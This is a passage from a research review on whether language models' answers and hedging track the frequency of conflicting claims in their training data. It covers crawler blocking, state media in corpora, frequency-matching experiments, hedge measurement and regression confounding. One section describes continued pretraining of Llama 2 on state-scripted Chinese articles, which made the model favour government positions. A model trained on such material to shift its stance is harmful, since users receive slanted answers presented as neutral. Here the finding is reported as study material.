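The researchers also measured whether "hyperpartisan" sites, meaning those shared on Twitter mostly by registered Democrats or mostly by registered Republicans, had become more prominent in FineWeb. The share of tokens from such sites rose from 27.7 per cent in 2020 to 31.0 per cent in 2025, a relative increase of 12 per cent. But the paper's discussion gives much larger increases between the periods before and after 2023, of 54.6 per cent for left-wing sites and 43.5 per cent for right-wing ones. The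 researchers don't explain the difference, so the study is better evidence that the share rose than of how much it rose. They don't claim that blocking caused the change.

Blocking also weakens the case for using an open corpus as a stand-in for a commercial one. The *Wall Street Journal*, the *Washington Post* and *Le Monde*, among others, allow OpenAI's crawlers but block other companies' crawlers. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti attribute this to licensing agreements. OpenAI may therefore train on recent journalism that open corpora lack.

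### State media in training text

Li and colleagues found a similar change among state media. In English web crawls, outlets under state editorial control supplied 39 per cent of state media pages in 2013 and 93 per cent in 2025. The rise is similar with labels from 2022, from 33 to 82 per cent. Most of the recent jump came after mid-2024, when independent public broadcasters began to disappear from the crawls. The researchers attribute the disappearance to broadcasters blocking crawlers.

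The 93 per cent is a share of state media only, and state media of all kinds fell from 0.36 per cent of English pages in 2013 to 0.19 per cent in 2025. Together, these figures imply that controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent of all English pages, while independent state outlets fell from about 0.22 to 0.01 per cent. For most English claims, state media make up too little of the corpus to affect a count much.

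State media matter more in languages with little text online. They supply 17.8 per cent of the Uyghur pages in FineWeb-2 and 7.8 per cent of the Belarusian ones, and controlled outlets account for nearly 60 per cent of those state media pages in each language. State media can also dominate a narrow subject. The researchers' sample of Russian and Ukrainian state media in English had 215,984 Russian articles and 4,066 Ukrainian ones. On most topics related to Crimea, 95 to 99 per cent of the factual statements they extracted came from the Russian side. If every statement followed its government's position, the conflict probability on those topics would be below 0.1, which would suggest near agreement even though the two countries are fighting over Crimea.

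Waight and colleagues found the same kind of concentration in Chinese. They matched state-coordinated text to 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents overall, but to between 3 and 24 per cent of those that mentioned particular political leaders and institutions. Suppose 24 per cent of the documents about an institution repeated official praise and the rest were evenly split. The praise would raise the net stance from 0 to 0.24 but lower the conflict probability only from 0.50 to 0.47. A researcher who reported only the conflict probability would hardly notice the official text.

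To test whether such text can change a model's answers, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model with little Chinese in its training data, on Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Unscripted articles from state-controlled media on similar topics and from similar dates had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web pages.

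One of their examples shows how this could affect hedging. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model said yes, the model trained on unscripted state media called China a hybrid, and the model trained on scripted articles said no. The hybrid answer sounds like a balanced judgement, but only the training text had changed. A single example can't show how often this happens, but it supports the third view's main point, that text can make a model more cautious without any change in the evidence.

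## Whether models reproduce the frequencies in their training text

Training text can change a model's answers, as the experiment with Chinese state media showed. But a count works as a baseline only if the answers change roughly in proportion to it. If 70 per cent of the text on a claim supports it, and nothing else influences the model, the model should support the claim about 70 per cent of the time. There is a good mathematical reason to expect this, but experiments with planted contradictions match the prediction only in some cases.

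### Why training rewards matching

During pretraining, a model gives a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model to reduce its *cross-entropy loss*. This is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens that actually came next. Suppose the same question appears many times in the corpus, followed by "yes" 70 per cent of the time and "no" 30 per cent. If the model gives "yes" a probability of q, its average loss is

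−0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

| Probability given to "yes" | Average loss |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 |
| 0.90 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 |

The loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, its true share. A model that is almost sure of "yes" has a slightly lower loss on the 70 per cent of cases where "yes" follows, but a much higher loss on the rest.

The answers a user sees also depend on how the program chooses tokens. Drawing them in proportion to their probabilities gives a 70/30 split. Always taking the most probable token, as many evaluations do, gives "yes" every time. A setting called temperature allows splits in between, and at 0.5 the model would answer "yes" 84 per cent of the time. A researcher comparing answers with a count should therefore read the probabilities directly or sample at a temperature of 1.

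Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a more general argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They take all the texts to which a model gives more than a certain probability, and compare their total probability with their share of the training text. If the two differ, scaling the model's probabilities for the whole set up or down would reduce the loss. A model that can make this adjustment therefore hasn't reached its lowest loss until the two match. In this limited sense, training makes the model *calibrated*.

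The same algebra applies to other sets, such as all the texts that support a claim. If these make up 70 per cent of the text on the claim and the model gives them a probability of 90 per cent, reducing that probability towards 70 per cent lowers the loss.

A model can match the overall frequencies in its training text without matching the frequencies for each claim. If documents split 90/10 on one claim and 50/50 on another that is equally common, a model that split 70/30 on both would be right overall but wrong about each claim. Kalai and colleagues make a similar point about their own measure, which a model could satisfy even by giving every text the same probability.

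They also reproduce OpenAI's chart showing that the pretrained GPT-4 model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. When the model gave an answer a probability of 70 per cent, the answer was right about 70 per cent of the time. This measures correctness and doesn't directly measure how many documents supported the answer. The paper's theorems also assume that the training text contains no errors, so they don't cover a dispute in which one side is wrong.

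Their formal model allows for training text in which some writers answer "I don't know". A language model that matched the frequencies in such text would output "I don't know" as often as the writers did, even when it had learned the answer. So if models match frequencies, a 70/30 split between supporters and opponents predicts how often a model's output takes each side, but not how often it hedges. The amount of hedging would instead match the rate of phrases such as "experts disagree" in similar text.

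### Context, exposure and capacity

In the 70/30 example, the same question precedes every answer, but in a real corpus the split depends on the context. In the previous section, 97 per cent of the journal articles supported claim A, while the forum posts split evenly. A model should support the claim about 97 per cent of the time when it continues a text that reads like a journal article, and about half the time when the text reads like a forum post. Both figures differ from the 62 per cent support in the whole corpus, and it isn't obvious which kind of text a user's question most resembles.

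Models may also ignore context that determines the answer. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of a question that asks whether a description fits Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein. The description says the physicist did not formulate special relativity, but a model may still choose Einstein because his name and the theory occur together so often. The researchers wrote 2,925 questions in which one fact ruled out one of two similar scientists. In one version of the test, models from four companies chose the wrong scientist between 2.5 and 37.2 per cent of the time, often after correctly answering a separate question about the deciding fact.

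The researchers attribute such errors to the more frequent association overriding the less frequent one. However, their theorem largely assumes this result, because it supposes that the prompt does not change the relative probability of the two candidates. The test shows that models sometimes fail to use a fact they have learned, but it is weaker evidence that frequency is the reason.

A model also has to see enough text about a claim to learn how the text divides on it. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a calibrated model's error rate must be at least the share of training examples whose question occurs only once, minus some correction terms. If 20 per cent of the examples are birthdays that appear only once, the proven minimum is about 19 per cent with a billion examples, but only about 8 per cent with a million, because the correction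 terms are larger. By contrast, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) states that recurring regularities such as grammar do not produce unavoidable errors.

A model's answers can also vary because its training text says little about the topic. If seven obscure pages credit an invention to one person and three credit it to another, a model that has learned neither name may give dozens of plausible inventors across its answers, a spread that the pages' conflict probability of 0.42 would not predict.

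To reproduce the frequencies in its training text, a model also needs enough capacity to tell contexts apart. Kalai and colleagues use the example of a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from the previous two. It has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" and "He lost it and was completely out of" with "his mind". The model can use only the words "out of", so it gives the same probabilities in both cases, and on average at least half of its answers are wrong. Its probabilities look evenly split between "her" and "his" even though the text always has the same completion in each context.

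### Equal numbers of right and wrong answers

Nobody knows the exact split between conflicting claims in a large commercial model's training text. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) avoided this problem by training small models from scratch on text with a known split. The main corpus contained 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct worked solution and once with a corrupted one. A model that simply reproduced these frequencies would divide probability equally between the two solutions.

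In one condition, the errors were random, so nothing in a problem indicated which mistake would follow. In the other, the solutions applied the same false rule to every problem of a given type. For example, they might always expand a(b + c) as ab + c.

Measuring the result is harder than it seems. Suppose a random error can take ten forms. A model that matches frequencies but can't predict which error goes with which problem gives 50 per cent to the correct solution and 5 per cent to each of the ten errors. The correct solution then beats any single error by ten to one, although the model gives right and wrong solutions equal weight overall. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of every error that the program could have produced:

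correct share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible error))

The table compares this share with a simpler test, how often the correct solution received a higher probability than the one error in the corpus. The last column covers only problems whose solutions are equally long, because longer solutions tend to receive lower probabilities.

| Parameters in the model | Random errors, correct share | Random errors, comparisons won | Consistent errors, correct share |
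|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 71.7% | 46.7% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 84.1% | 48.3% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 89.2% | 48.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 87.4% | 49.3% |

With random errors, the largest of these models assigned 59.0 per cent to the correct solutions, nine points more than their frequency in the training text. A model of the same size trained on a second corpus, built differently, assigned them 59.4 per cent. Every model would have appeared to strongly prefer correct answers under the simpler test.

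The shares below 50 per cent do not show that small models are biased towards mistakes, because models this small are too weak to test frequency matching properly. When Krestnikov trained models on similar problems with no errors, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a probability of 99.7 per cent, but the smallest gave it only 64.1 per cent and spread the rest over solutions that never occurred in its training text.

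When the errors were consistent, the correct share stayed close to 50 per cent at every size, as frequency matching predicts. In a further set of models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, it ranged from 49.3 to 50.7 per cent. The one exception was a false rule that altered only the first multiplication in a problem, for which the correct share was 55.6 per cent in the 86-million-parameter model. Krestnikov has no explanation for this.

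The correct answer also got more than its share when random errors outnumbered it. With two random errors for each correct solution, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answer 44.9 per cent, against the 33.3 per cent that matching predicts. With four, it gave 36.1 per cent, against a predicted 20 per cent. Comparing only solutions of equal length reduces the model's figures to 40.9 and 31.4 per cent, still well above the predictions.

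For consistent errors, Krestnikov reports only comparisons at unequal frequencies. When 60 per cent of the solutions were wrong, the smallest model gave the wrong solution a higher probability than the correct one on 72 per cent of problems. When 80 per cent were wrong, it did so on 90 per cent of problems. These figures are shares of problems rather than probabilities, so they don't show that the model exaggerated the majority. A model that matched the frequencies exactly would favour the wrong solution on every problem in both cases.

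Another experiment suggests that the predictability of the errors matters. The wrong answers again varied, but the last digit of one number in the problem determined which wrong answer appeared. In a model with 474 million parameters, the correct share was 43.4 per cent, compared with 54.9 per cent when the errors were unpredictable. A model with 3.08 billion parameters showed the same pattern. Krestnikov cautions that the lower figure could reflect weaker arithmetic instead of a shift towards the wrong answers. In an earlier version of the work, Krestnikov explained the results by how compactly a model can store each kind of answer, but withdrew that claim after better measurements failed to support it.

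If disputes in ordinary text work the same way, a count should predict a model's answers better when each side repeats a consistent position, as pages claiming that vaccines cause autism largely do. Scattered mistakes would have a less than proportional effect. If half of all documents date an event to 1847 and the other half give many different years, a model might well assign 1847 a probability above one half. These predictions extrapolate from small models and mathematics, although Krestnikov found a similar result for consistent errors in Wikipedia text. Models trained half on original paragraphs and half on paragraphs with a fixed set of swapped names, such as "Japan" for every "France", did not favour the originals.

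### Two biographies of the same person

A model can work out the correct answers to the mathematical problems. *Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) instead tests arbitrary facts. The researchers invented 2,000 people and wrote a short biography of each. For 1,000 of them, they added a second biography that gave a different university or employer. For example, one biography of Niels Cavalli says he studied at the University of Ukopnwm, and the other says the University of Ohfgrgr. The researchers continued pretraining four existing models on these texts, then asked each model to complete a sentence about the disputed fact.

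The models gave the answer from the second biography for 486 to 503 of the 1,000 people, almost exactly half, so on average the answers matched the frequencies in the text. But the researchers always took the most probable answer, so a model would give the same answer about Cavalli every time. An even split across people does not show that a model gave both answers equal probability for each person.

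The text gave both answers equal support, but the probabilities for one of the models, GPT-2 XL, show that it typically leaned towards one of them. The gap between the two answers' probabilities for each person, ignoring its direction, averaged 0.27. That corresponds to a split of about 64/36 if the two answers took up all the probability, and a more uneven split if they took up less. With two other wordings of the prompt, the average gap was 0.36, or 68/32 on the same assumption. These leanings mostly cancelled out across all the people, so the first answer had on average only about 0.02 more probability than the second.

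The researchers then looked for the *attention heads* that influenced each model's choice. Attention heads are components that carry information from one part of a text to another. When a model gave the second answer about a person, the researchers switched off the 30 heads that contributed most to that answer. This switched the model to the first answer in 43 to 65 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Amplifying the heads that contributed most to the first answer changed the output in 84 to 99 per cent of cases.

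So the models seem to have kept both answers and given the one with the stronger signal. A confident reply is therefore poor evidence that the training text agreed on the answer. The models also became less certain in their last few layers, whereas models trained without the second biographies became more certain there.

Amplifying the heads worked less often on real disputes, succeeding in only 48 to 78 per cent of cases on DynamicQA, a dataset of real facts that includes disputed ones. Pham and colleagues suggest that the models' original training text already contained both answers, and nobody had controlled how often each appeared. They also note that the paper introducing DynamicQA found models to be more uncertain about disputable facts than about settled ones. A baseline requires uncertainty to be higher for disputed facts, but this finding doesn't show that it rises in proportion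 to disagreement.

The planted conflicts also differ from natural ones because the researchers introduced them after pretraining, by training GPT-2 XL on the biographies for 40 passes. They ran each experiment only once. Two biographies are also very few, and a model would probably show less random leaning on a claim with thousands of documents on each side, though this study doesn't show how much less.

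Style can also affect which claim a model favors. *Formality is Favored* (2024) found that models trained on conflicting text tend to follow the version that is more formal and has fewer spelling mistakes. If well-edited articles support a claim and an equal number of careless posts oppose it, a model may therefore lean towards support.

### From corpus count to exposure

In these experiments, the researchers knew how often each answer appeared in the model's training text. Counting answers in a public corpus only approximates that frequency, because developers filter documents and repeat some of them, up to seven times in Dolma 3.

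The next table shows how much this can matter. In an invented corpus, 700 documents support a claim and 300 oppose it. The 800 forum posts divide 660 to 140 in favour, and the 200 academic papers divide 40 to 160 against. If the model sees each paper w times and each post once, the supporting share of its exposure is

(660 + 40w) / (800 + 200w).

| What the developer does | Supporting share | Conflict probability |
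|---|---|---|
| Uses every document once | 70% | 0.42 |
| Removes half the forum posts from each side | 62% | 0.47 |
| Repeats the papers 4 times | 51% | 0.50 |
| Repeats the papers 7 times | 43% | 0.49 |
| Repeats the papers 7 times and removes half the posts | 34% | 0.45 |

Repeating the papers seven times turns a majority for the claim into a minority, without adding or changing any document. A researcher who expected 70 per cent support and found 43 per cent might attribute the difference to post-training, when it came entirely from the source mix. The conflict probability changes much less, from 0.42 to 0.49, so this error would affect a baseline for how divided the text is less than a baseline for which side has more support.

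In the table, training on one paper seven times counts the same as training on seven papers once each, which is only an approximation. Repeating one paper may teach a model to recite it without making the model much more likely to express the same opinion in other words, whereas seven papers would present the opinion in several wordings.

A count also leaves out the order of the training text, and text that arrives late can have an influence out of proportion to its quantity. The state-scripted articles in the Llama 2 experiment, for example, came last. They would probably have had far less effect if they had been scattered through the original pretraining text.

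A researcher using a stand-in corpus does not know how the developer weighted or ordered the training text, and the documents themselves may differ. Counting each source type separately still gives a range for the baseline. In the example, the supporting share is 20 per cent in the papers and 82.5 per cent in the posts, so the combined share must fall between those figures however the developer weights the two sources. If a model supported the claim 95 per cent of the time, reweighting these sources could not explain it, but filtering one side more heavily than the other within a source could.

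### What a departure can reveal

A departure from the corpus count can be a sign that something other than the pretraining text, such as post-training, influenced the model. But these results show that sizeable departures also occur without any such influence. Krestnikov's 86-million-parameter model departed from its text by nine points because the errors were unpredictable. In the biography study, GPT-2 XL was about 14 points away from an even split on a typical person. Reweighting shifted the invented example by 27 points.

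Even a large departure on a single claim therefore means little. If the leanings in the biography study followed a normal distribution and the two answers took up all the probability, about one person in twenty would show a departure of more than 33 points by chance. Random leanings cancel out when averaged over many claims, so the corresponding margin falls to about 7 points for 25 claims and 3 points for 100. These margins are rough and don't allow for biases that affect every claim in the same way, such as a developer's decision to repeat academic papers.

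Evidence of outside pressure is therefore strong when a model departs from the frequencies in its training text in the same direction on many claims, and by more than any plausible weighting of the sources could produce. It is stronger if the base model does not show the same pattern.

Training a model to do well on tests can also make it hedge less than its pretraining text would suggest. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong. On such a test, a model that is 70 per cent sure of an answer scores 0.7 on average by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost nine points, as they propose for one version of a fairer test, guessing would score −2 on average and the model would do better to abstain. Developers who train models for the usual tests may therefore remove hedges that the models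 learned from the pretraining text. They may also train the same model to be cautious about politics, and the two pressures could cancel out, so hedging that matches the count doesn't show that the model was under neither pressure.

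## Judging a model's hedging with an imperfect baseline

To find out whether a model hedges more on sensitive subjects than its training text explains, a researcher has to measure hedging and control for disagreement in that text. Errors in the estimate of disagreement can make sensitivity appear to matter when it doesn't, even in a study of thousands of topics.

### Counting hedge words

The simplest way to measure hedging is to count words and phrases from a list, such as "might", "tends to" and "it seems". Many of them have other uses. "About" is a hedge in "about 50 people" but not in "a book about tax". *Investigating Subjective Factors of Argument Strength* (2025) therefore combines a word list with simple rules of syntax, and divides the count by the number of tokens to correct for text length. The method was less accurate on arguments than on the kind of text it was developed for,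 so anyone who borrows a list should check it by hand on a sample of the model's answers.

Hedge counts can rise for reasons unrelated to doubt. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) counted hedges per sentence and found significantly more when the prompt mentioned the user's emotional state, in 35 of 49 combinations of emotion and model. Models also hedged more when they disagreed with the user than when they agreed. A distressed question about abortion could therefore get more hedges than a calm question about tax, whatever the training text contains, so researchers should ask about every topic in the same neutral tone.

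Academic fields also differ in how strongly they state their claims. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (2026), a language model rated authors' claims as weakest in the humanities and social sciences and strongest in the formal sciences. Many sensitive topics belong to the social sciences, so a model that imitated each field's usual style would hedge more on those topics even if nobody had trained it to avoid offence.

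Instead of counting words, a researcher can have a language model grade each answer. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 4. "It depends" and "in some cases" count as hedges, but empty filler and telling the user "you're completely right" do not.

Counting hedge words also misses answers that hedge by being vague. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, point out that an uncertain speaker can give a less precise answer instead of adding "possibly". A model unsure whether something happened in 2019 or 2020 might answer "around 2020". They describe a claim by the possibilities it rules out. A precise claim rules out many, a vague one fewer, and a refusal to answer none. By this description, vagueness and refusal are degrees of the same behaviour, so a study that counts only hedge words could miss much of it.

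### Stated confidence, refusal to commit and repeated answers

A researcher can also ask a model how confident it is, but its stated confidence depends on how the researcher asks. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, showed six models an answer to an exam question and asked how likely it was to be correct. The answer appeared either as the model's own earlier reply or as one supplied by the user. The models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own, by an average of 18 percentage points when they gave a percentage and 27 points when they chose from seven levels between "very low" and "very high". A study of disputed claims should therefore present every claim in the same position in the conversation.

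A model can avoid committing to a position without using hedge words, for example by only listing arguments on both sides. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, had a language model grade answers from 0, for refusals and extreme hedging, to 5, for direct and thoughtful help. They used these grades in training, alongside a separate grade for political balance, because a model can look perfectly balanced by being equally evasive with everyone. But a low grade can also mean an answer was shallow, so a study of hedging would need a scale for commitment alone.

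The spread of a model's repeated answers can indicate its confidence without any judgement about wording. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. For base models that answered with a word or a sentence, this confidence closely matched how often the answers were right. It was less reliable for instruction-tuned models and models that reasoned step by step. On disputed questions, confidence can be compared with the support share in the corpus instead of with accuracy. But the spread doesn't reveal a hedge that the model repeats in every answer, so it cannot replace a grade for commitment.

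### Do hedge words reflect a model's confidence?

Either measure would do if hedge words closely tracked the spread of a model's answers. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether they do, using 13 models and 11 datasets. For each sentence in an answer, they sampled further answers to the same question and had a language model check how many contradicted the sentence. If two out of ten did, the model's confidence in the sentence was 0.8. They then averaged the confidence of the sentences that contained a particular phrase, such as "I think". This gives each phrase a value based on how the model uses it, which may differ from how people do.

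These values predicted a model's confidence fairly well on new questions from the same dataset, with an average error between 0.08 and 0.16, depending on the model. On other datasets, the error rose to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. "Probably" may therefore indicate a different level of confidence in an answer about history than in one about medicine.

Most models seemed to rank the phrases in much the same order across datasets, largely because the ranking included sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those sentences out, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether a model hedges is therefore more informative than which phrase it chooses, and a researcher has little reason to weight "perhaps" differently from "probably".

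The prompts told the models to use a hedge when uncertain, so the results may not apply to unprompted hedging. A hedged sentence is also harder to contradict than an unhedged one, which could make the models look more confident in their hedged sentences than they were. Even so, the results are a good reason to report hedge words and the spread of answers separately.

### Answers based on conflicting documents

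Another approach is to give a model documents that disagree and see whether its answer acknowledges the disagreement. *ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) splits an answer into short claims and labels each document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. One score is the share of claims that some documents support and others contradict. The other is the share of contradicting documents among those that take a side, averaged over the claims. A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it. Hedging therefore lowers both scores, because a claim such as "vaccines are safe for most people, with some exceptions" can gain support from documents on both sides of the debate.

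The second score differs from the conflict probability because it depends on which claim the model makes. If nine documents out of ten contradict a claim, the claim scores 0.9, although two random documents would conflict only 18 per cent of the time. If the model asserts the opposite claim, the score is 0.1. The score helps find answers that confidently take a minority position, but a low value can mean either that the model hedged or that its answer matched the majority.

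On 2,293 test cases, the method was 93 per cent accurate at deciding whether a claim had documents both for and against it. The researchers then had three models write short reports from conflicting web pages on 100 contentious questions. More than half of the claims in the reports had documents on both sides, and telling the models to hedge made little difference. With detailed instructions, the share fell from 51.3 to 50.2 per cent for GPT-5.4 Mini and rose from 53.9 to 55.8 per cent for Qwen3-32B. This may be partly because the method splits "A reports X, but B reports Y" into two unqualified claims and ignores the contrast. It also gives a conspiracy site the same weight as a medical authority.

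Conflict between documents doesn't always make a model less certain. Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, gave six models 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supported the correct answer and one that opposed it. Four of the models became more certain when the correct page came before an incorrect one. Reversing the order of the two pages changed 11 to 25 per cent of answers. These pages were in the prompt, not the pretraining text, so the results may not carry over. But they suggest that researchers should measure the link between disagreement and hedging instead of assuming it.

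### The regression test

A *regression* estimates how much an outcome changes with one variable while holding others constant. For each of many claims, the researcher records how much the model hedges (H), the estimated disagreement in the corpus (X) and how sensitive the topic is (S), then fits

H = constant + β₁X + β₂S + remainder.

If β₂ is clearly above zero, the model hedges more on sensitive topics than on other topics with the same estimated disagreement. The researcher might conclude that training to avoid offence caused the extra hedging.

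Sensitivity needs its own measure. People could rate how likely a careless answer is to cause offence, without seeing the model's answers or the corpus counts. A cruder option is to sort topics into groups, as *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) did in an audit of DeepSeek, a Chinese model. It found that the model's reasoning and final answers matched less closely for three sensitive groups than for a neutral baseline group. One sensitive group was environment and rural issues, where the researchers saw no overt censorship. Group labels like these would assign the same sensitivity to disputes about farm subsidies and climate policy.

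A researcher interested in developers' incentives could instead record whether a developer's published rules mention the topic. These incentives could plausibly have a large effect, because a little training can change how readily a model commits to an answer. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to be balanced and helpful on political questions using only about 1,000 prompts, and its helpfulness score rose from 52 to 95 per cent.

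Even a correctly estimated β₂ wouldn't show why the model hedges more on sensitive subjects. Human writers may hedge more on them, and the model may have learned this from the pretraining text. The evidence on those subjects may also be weaker. Controlling for the quality of the evidence, academic field and the frequency of hedging phrases near the topic in the corpus would help rule out such explanations, though each would also need a good measure.

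### How measurement error creates a false effect

The regression can show an effect of sensitivity even when hedging depends only on disagreement. Suppose a model's hedging depends on the true disagreement, D, with effect b, and sensitivity, S, has no effect. Sensitive topics tend to be more disputed, so S and D have a correlation of r. The researcher has only X, an estimate of D. Its *reliability*, q, is the share of its variation across topics that reflects true disagreement rather than error. All the variables are standardised to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

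If the errors in X are independent of everything else, the three correlations are

- between sensitivity and hedging: br
- between the estimate and hedging: b√q
- between the estimate and sensitivity: r√q.

In a regression with two standardised predictors, the coefficient for sensitivity is its correlation with hedging, minus the product of the other two correlations, all divided by 1 minus the square of the correlation between the predictors. Substituting gives

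β₂ = (br − b√q × r√q) / (1 − r²q) = br(1 − q) / (1 − qr²).

The true effect of sensitivity is zero, so this whole amount is error. The table shows its size when b = 1, the extreme case in which disagreement fully determines hedging. At b = 0.5, every value would be half as large.

| Correlation of sensitivity with disagreement (r) | q = 0.5 | q = 0.8 | q = 0.9 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0 |
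| 0.6 | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0 |

With r = 0.6 and q = 0.5, topics one standard deviation more sensitive than average would appear to get 0.37 standard deviations of extra hedging, even if sensitivity had no effect. The estimate captures only part of the disagreement, and sensitivity is correlated with the rest, so the regression attributes some of disagreement's effect to sensitivity. If sensitivity does affect hedging, this false effect is added to the real one.

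Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) give an everyday example in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*. More people drown in swimming pools on days when shops sell more ice cream, because hot weather increases both. The researchers simulated 120 summer days and controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which had a reliability of 0.4. Ice cream sales still seemed to predict drownings, with a correlation of 0.33. When they controlled for the recorded temperature instead, the correlation was −0.02. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times with the heat ratings, and the false link was statistically significant in 92 per cent of the runs.

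Adding topics doesn't help, because it makes the estimate of β₂ more precise without moving it towards zero. With b = 0.5, r = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the false effect is 0.18. It would be significant in a standard test about a quarter of the time with 50 topics, about 72 per cent of the time with 200, and almost always with 1,000. Westfall and Yarkoni found the same pattern across many settings. In one with 30,000 observations and a reliability of 0.4, the false-positive rate was 76 per cent.

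The choice of topics also affects reliability. For the eight policy issues in the earlier table, the conflict probabilities in the pretraining text have a standard deviation of about 0.07. If the typical error in each were 0.05, only about half of the variance would reflect real differences between topics, so q would be about 0.5. A set of topics that ranged from settled to evenly disputed might have a standard deviation of 0.15, and with the same error, q would be about 0.9. A study should therefore include plenty of settled claims, ideally some sensitive and some not.

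### When the errors depend on sensitivity

The formula assumes that the errors don't depend on how sensitive a topic is, but they often will. A classifier that mistakes more supporters for opponents on sensitive topics could exaggerate disagreement there, while a search that misses one side's slang or coded language would usually understate it.

The next table uses b = 1, r = 0.6 and q = 0.8, and varies the correlation between sensitivity and the errors in the estimate.

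| Correlation of errors with sensitivity | False effect of sensitivity |
|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.19 |

In the last row, the model would seem to hedge less on sensitive topics than the disagreement about them warrants. This apparent shortfall would hide a real effect of 0.19 in the opposite direction by canceling it out. Any classifier correction should therefore use separate error rates for sensitive and other topics.

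### Reducing the false effect

The first step is to find out how reliable the estimate is. If a researcher makes two equally reliable estimates for every topic, with independent errors, the correlation between them equals the reliability, q. To keep the errors independent, the two estimates need to differ in as many ways as possible. For example, one could use keyword search, one classifier and half of the corpus, and the other could use embedding search, a different classifier and the other half. The correlation of 0.96 among the four pretraining sets in the policy study isn't a measure of reliability, because the same classifier labelled them all and would have repeated its mistakes in each.

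Averaging the two estimates raises a reliability of 0.5 to 0.67, which only reduces the false effect from 0.37 to 0.26. A better method, *instrumental variables*, keeps the estimates separate. The researcher predicts the first estimate from the second estimate and sensitivity, then regresses hedging on that prediction and sensitivity. The second estimate can't predict the errors in the first, so the prediction leaves those errors out, and with enough topics the false effect disappears. But if both estimates share an error, such as failing to account for slang, that error remains in the prediction.

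*Errors-in-variables models* correct for a known or assumed reliability. In the simple case here, the corrected coefficient is

β₂ = (sh − xs × xh / q) / (1 − xs² / q)

where sh is the observed correlation between sensitivity and hedging, xs the one between the estimate and sensitivity, and xh the one between the estimate and hedging. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which apply the same idea to more variables by treating each measurement as an imperfect sign of an unobserved quantity. A blog post listed under *statistical control* adds a practical warning about Bayesian versions of such models. They seem to remove the false effect only if the model also allows the unobserved quantities to be correlated with each other.

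If the reliability is unknown, the researcher can repeat the correction for a range of assumed reliabilities. Suppose the observed correlations are 0.5 between sensitivity and hedging, 0.4 between the estimate and sensitivity, and 0.6 between the estimate and hedging.

| Assumed reliability | Corrected effect of sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.14 |
| 0.48 | 0 |

The effect reaches zero when q = xs × xh / sh, which is 0.48 here. Readers can use this break-even value to judge how bad the estimate would have to be to account for the whole result. Westfall and Yarkoni applied a similar check to two personality questionnaires that both measure agreeableness. Both questionnaires seemed to help predict drug use, but that conclusion required reliabilities of at least 0.92, and the researchers estimated them at 0.73 and 0.79.

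Correcting for error requires more topics. In one set of simulations by Westfall and Yarkoni, detecting a modest effect (a partial correlation of 0.2) with 80 per cent probability took about 200 observations if the control variable was perfectly reliable, 400 if its reliability was 0.8, and 2,300 if it was 0.4. A hedging study as small as the court study, which had 32 rulings, could detect only a very large effect of sensitivity, so making the counts more reliable may help more than adding claims.

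A simpler design is *matching*, which pairs each sensitive topic with an ordinary one that has the same estimated disagreement. It has the same problem, though the problem is harder to see. Suppose the average conflict probability is 0.40 for sensitive topics and 0.20 for ordinary ones, and the estimates have a reliability of 0.5 within each group. If the researcher pairs topics estimated at 0.30, the true average will be 0.35 for the sensitive topics and 0.25 for the ordinary ones, because errors lowered many of the sensitive estimates and raised many of the ordinary ones. The sensitive topics are therefore still more disputed. Matching works well only if the counts are accurate, which may be feasible for a few dozen pairs with large hand-labelled samples.

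### Other baselines

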